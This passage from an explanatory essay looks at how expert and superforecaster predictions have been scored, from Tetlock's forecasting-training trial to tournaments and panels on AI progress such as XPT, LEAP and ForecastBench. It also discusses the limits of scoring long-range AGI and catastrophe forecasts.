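| 2011–12 | 0.42 (152 people) | 0.38 (232 people) | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 (194) | 0.34 (205) | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 (116) | 0.32 (97) | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 (131) | 0.35 (102) | 7% |

The first year's range covers two versions of the tutorial, which worked about equally well. The gain is modest, but it lasted through tournaments of eight months or more, which is remarkable for an hour's work. Because participants were assigned at random, the tutorial is the most likely cause.

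The trial had weaknesses too. Chang and colleagues counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so if the tutorial drove away weaker forecasters, the results would overstate its benefit. Returning forecasters also stayed in the same group each year. Among newcomers alone, the improvement was 10%, 3% and 7% in the last three tournaments. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the groups were small. Trained forecasters who said they had used comparison classes scored better, but they chose when to use them, so the trial cannot establish that this advice improved their scores.

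The part of Tetlock's research that most resembles a medical trial tested a way of teaching people to forecast. It doesn't show whether any particular expert is worth listening to.

### What scores miss

Many important questions are too vague or too distant to score. Shankar Vedantam, who hosts Hidden Brain, told Tetlock that people want to know who will win the standoff between the United States and Russia, while superforecasters answer narrower questions, such as whether Russia will invade Ukraine within 18 months. Tetlock called this "a very fair criticism" of the first forecasting tournaments. He also agreed that accuracy on important political and economic questions falls almost to chance beyond about ten years.

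His remedy is to choose narrow questions that add up to something important, and to give the quality of the questions as much weight as the accuracy of the answers. This helps, but someone still has to judge which narrow questions matter. Vedantam imagined an American in 1917 who learned that the share of workers in farming would fall from 40% to 2% within a century. That person could reasonably have predicted mass unemployment, and would have been wrong. Still, being unable to check a forecast about the distant future is no reason to believe it.

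Easy questions create the opposite problem, because they make weak forecasters look good. In 2012 several analysts won praise for predicting the presidential winner in all fifty American states. The book points out that anyone who had predicted the same result as in 2008 for every state would have got 48 right. Collins (2016), in *Why prediction is pointless*, mentions another easy case from Tetlock's earlier work, where nobody needed expertise to predict that war would not break out in Scandinavia in the 1990s. Chang and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each forecast's score with the average on the same question, so nobody gained by choosing easy ones. This method doesn't work for a columnist who predicts things nobody else has forecast, because there is no average to compare with.

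A forecast can also change what happens. If an analyst gives a 65% chance of an invasion and the government deters it by sending troops in response, the analyst scores 0.42 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, even if the warning saved the country. A forecaster's influence can also improve the score. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands, which would have made his predictions very accurate.

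The analyst could give two forecasts, one for what happens if the government sends troops and one for what happens if it doesn't. Only one can be scored, because the government cannot do both. A medical trial avoids this problem by using a control group, but a decision about a single war has no control group. Some policies can be tested as treatments are. Cochrane wanted a randomized trial of the "short, sharp shock" for young offenders, which would have been possible because there were many offenders.

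Finally, an expert's explanations may be worth hearing even if their predictions are not. Tetlock describes Tom Friedman as well known for his explanations, and a historian can explain a revolution without claiming to foresee the next one. A low forecasting score, or no score, doesn't make such work worthless. But when experts use an explanation to recommend a policy, they are also predicting that the policy will work. The cardiologists had an excellent explanation of why suppressing extra heartbeats should save lives, but a trial found that the drugs they used to do it increased deaths.

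### When intuition deserves trust

People often have to rely on experts whom nobody has scored. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and the psychologist Gary Klein had studied professionals whose intuition was excellent. They expected to disagree when they began working together, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

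An experienced fire commander meets both conditions. Burning buildings often give signs before they collapse, and a commander who misreads them finds out quickly. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders rarely compared options. They recognized a pattern, thought of one plausible action, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they saw a problem. The skill has limits, since even a veteran may never have seen a skyscraper fire with damaged heat shielding. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are similarly expert in only some of their work. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail.

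A political forecaster looking many years ahead fails both conditions, because feedback arrives too late to learn from and small accidents can change the course of events. Kahneman and Klein ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible" and cite Tetlock's early finding that his experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

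Forecasts for the coming months are a more hopeful case. The superforecasters' results suggest that politics is regular enough over such periods for skill to make a difference, and scoring provides the feedback that commentators usually lack. But feedback alone did little in the Good Judgment Project. Although participants could see their scores and rankings, Chang and colleagues found that those with a year's experience from the previous season were not significantly more accurate than newcomers.

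## What happened when predictions about AI were scored?

Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which applies the chapter's remedy to AI. It collects probabilities from AI experts and others, then scores them once the outcomes are known. As with political pundits, expertise doesn't establish forecasting skill. Knowing a great deal about AI systems from building them is no evidence that someone can predict how capable the systems will be in three years. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) connects such tests with Tetlock's original study. Experts can give plausible explanations whether they are right or wrong, but a prediction that might fail is a way to test the judgment behind the explanation.

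In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey. It contrasts company leaders, who foresee AI curing all diseases, with skeptics, who expect little more than a modest boost to productivity. The survey's first principle is "accountability", so the Institute asks for detailed, verifiable forecasts and can track whose are most accurate. The Institute does not assume that AI experts are bad forecasters. One reader of the announcement doubted that the experts were calibrated well enough for their dates to be informative, which can only be settled by scoring their forecasts.

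### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

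Neither superforecasters nor experts won overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

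But individual forecasters failed to beat two rules that require no expertise: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

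On AI the two groups differed much more. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
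| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by much more. If each figure is scored as a forecast of an event that happened, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.82 on the 0-to-1 scale and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. This is a harsh test, because it uses only four outcomes, which surprised nearly everyone, but it shows that the experts could beat the superforecasters without forecasting well.

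The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

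### Forecasts made since 2025

LEAP provides newer forecasts from a larger group. Its panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of its questions are about 2030 or later, but some results are already in.

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. His *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from LEAP and elsewhere. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen.

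Todd himself underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026, more than most panelists expected, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

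Todd's review is less rigorous than a scored tournament. He chose the examples, mostly compared single best guesses with results, and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. Its conclusion about company leaders is the least certain, because many of their predictions are hard to score. In December 2024, for example, Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but he gave no probability and there is no agreed test.

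Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked panelists in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous unsolved problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, a forecast of 60% by 2040 scores a respectable 0.16, because it covered any date before then, while a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. AI researchers were further off. Todd reports that more than 1,000 of them, surveyed in December 2024, gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd had given a 7% chance that it would happen by December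 2027.

Forecasts about AI can become outdated within weeks. The research group METR estimates the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In under three weeks, the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December.

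Superforecasters did not always expect the slowest progress. Another LEAP question was when AI systems would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of how well AI systems forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the answers published in February 2026: 2028 for the median superforecaster, 2030 for the median expert and 2033 for the public. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, discusses a podcast in which the election forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

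In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. By October, Harford reports, the best system scored 68.8 and the typical superforecaster 68.9 on an index where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, and that the AI systems have answered different questions since. The Institute adjusts for difficulty but concedes that its method grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems may largely copy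 prediction markets, since forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it was given. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a newer contest that compared humans and AI directly. Ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had won by 20 points.

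Some people who followed AI closely expected fast progress and came close to predicting it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research, but were 7 points too high on a programming test, 13 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Even this group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of only $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

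Other predictions were too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes AI soon taking over AI research and becoming superhuman. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. In the Epoch AI survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did not predict the year's results any better than the others did.

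### Why superforecasters did worse on AI

These results count against using the chapter to argue for replacing experts with superforecasters. On several AI questions, people with excellent records on other subjects did worse than people chosen for their knowledge. The chapter's main claim holds up better, since scoring revealed the superforecasters' weakness. Their records came mostly from questions about politics and economics, and nobody knew how far that skill would carry over to AI until the AI questions resolved.

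The most likely explanation is that superforecasters relied too much on past rates of change. Starting from similar past cases is usually good advice, and in the 2022 tournament even predicting no change beat individual forecasters. But it works badly when progress speeds up. Todd describes making this mistake in early 2025. It was unclear whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate it had shown since 2024, so Todd often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. Todd also overlooked that on a steady exponential trend, a benchmark score that has just risen from 2% to 4% should next double again, even though doubling from 10% to 20% looks like a much bigger jump. Both mistakes came from extending the wrong trend, so a forecaster could correct them and still use trends.

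The tournament's AI results are also weaker evidence than they look. Experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters gave it. If the outcomes were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI. But all four depended on rapid improvement in AI models, especially language models. If they amount to one surprise, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1, which favors the experts but falls well short of showing that they are generally better at forecasting AI.

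Nearly all of these forecasts also covered the same few years of unusually fast progress. Anyone who tended to expect rapid change would have scored well on AI in those years, and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture. If AI progress slows, the superforecasters' more cautious forecasts may start to score better.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than experts have. In LEAP, both groups rate how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average superforecaster's rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the average expert's rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The median superforecaster now expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Scoring should encourage people to revise their views, but more questions will have to resolve before it is clear whether superforecasters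 have revised theirs by the right amount.

### The forecasts nobody can score yet

Governments most want to know when AI will match people at nearly all intellectual work, a stage that many call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whether AI will cause a catastrophe. No one can score long-range forecasts of either yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also shows how unstable the estimates are. Between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. The wording of a survey question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

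Short-term scores have not helped to settle these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the 2022 participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the major risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the superforecasters' records nor the experts' better results on AI benchmarks can be relied on to show whether the danger is small or large.

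The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 against using such probabilities in policy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who advocate forecasting, had already accepted part of this objection in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). They conceded that tournaments are poorly suited to producing forecasts of existential risk that people can act on, because feedback is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. They proposed improving the questions and explanations as well as the forecasts.

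One remedy is to ask questions that can be scored sooner. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters put the chance at 1% and domain experts at 9%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP asked in 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, as well as smaller AI disasters and losses from cybercrime. Questions about the smaller events may give forecasters earlier feedback, but someone who predicts cybercrime well may still know little about human extinction.

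LEAP also uses its own panel as the judge. For one question, AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. The median expert expects this in 2050 if it happens this century, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The rule makes the question possible to score, but it means that forecasters are predicting other people's opinions about AI rather than AI progress itself. The Institute confused the two in an early report, which said that experts gave a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that such progress had happened. The Institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the mistake.

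The advocates' best reply is that governments will ask experts about AI anyway. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) notes that policymakers routinely do so. If an expert gives a probability, others can at least compare it with rival estimates now and score it later. This is a good reason to record forecasts, but not to treat a 5% estimate of catastrophe as if it came from a forecaster with a proven record on such questions.

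Sarma and colleagues suggest using AGI forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would make it less likely, so the review recommends asking what would happen under each policy.
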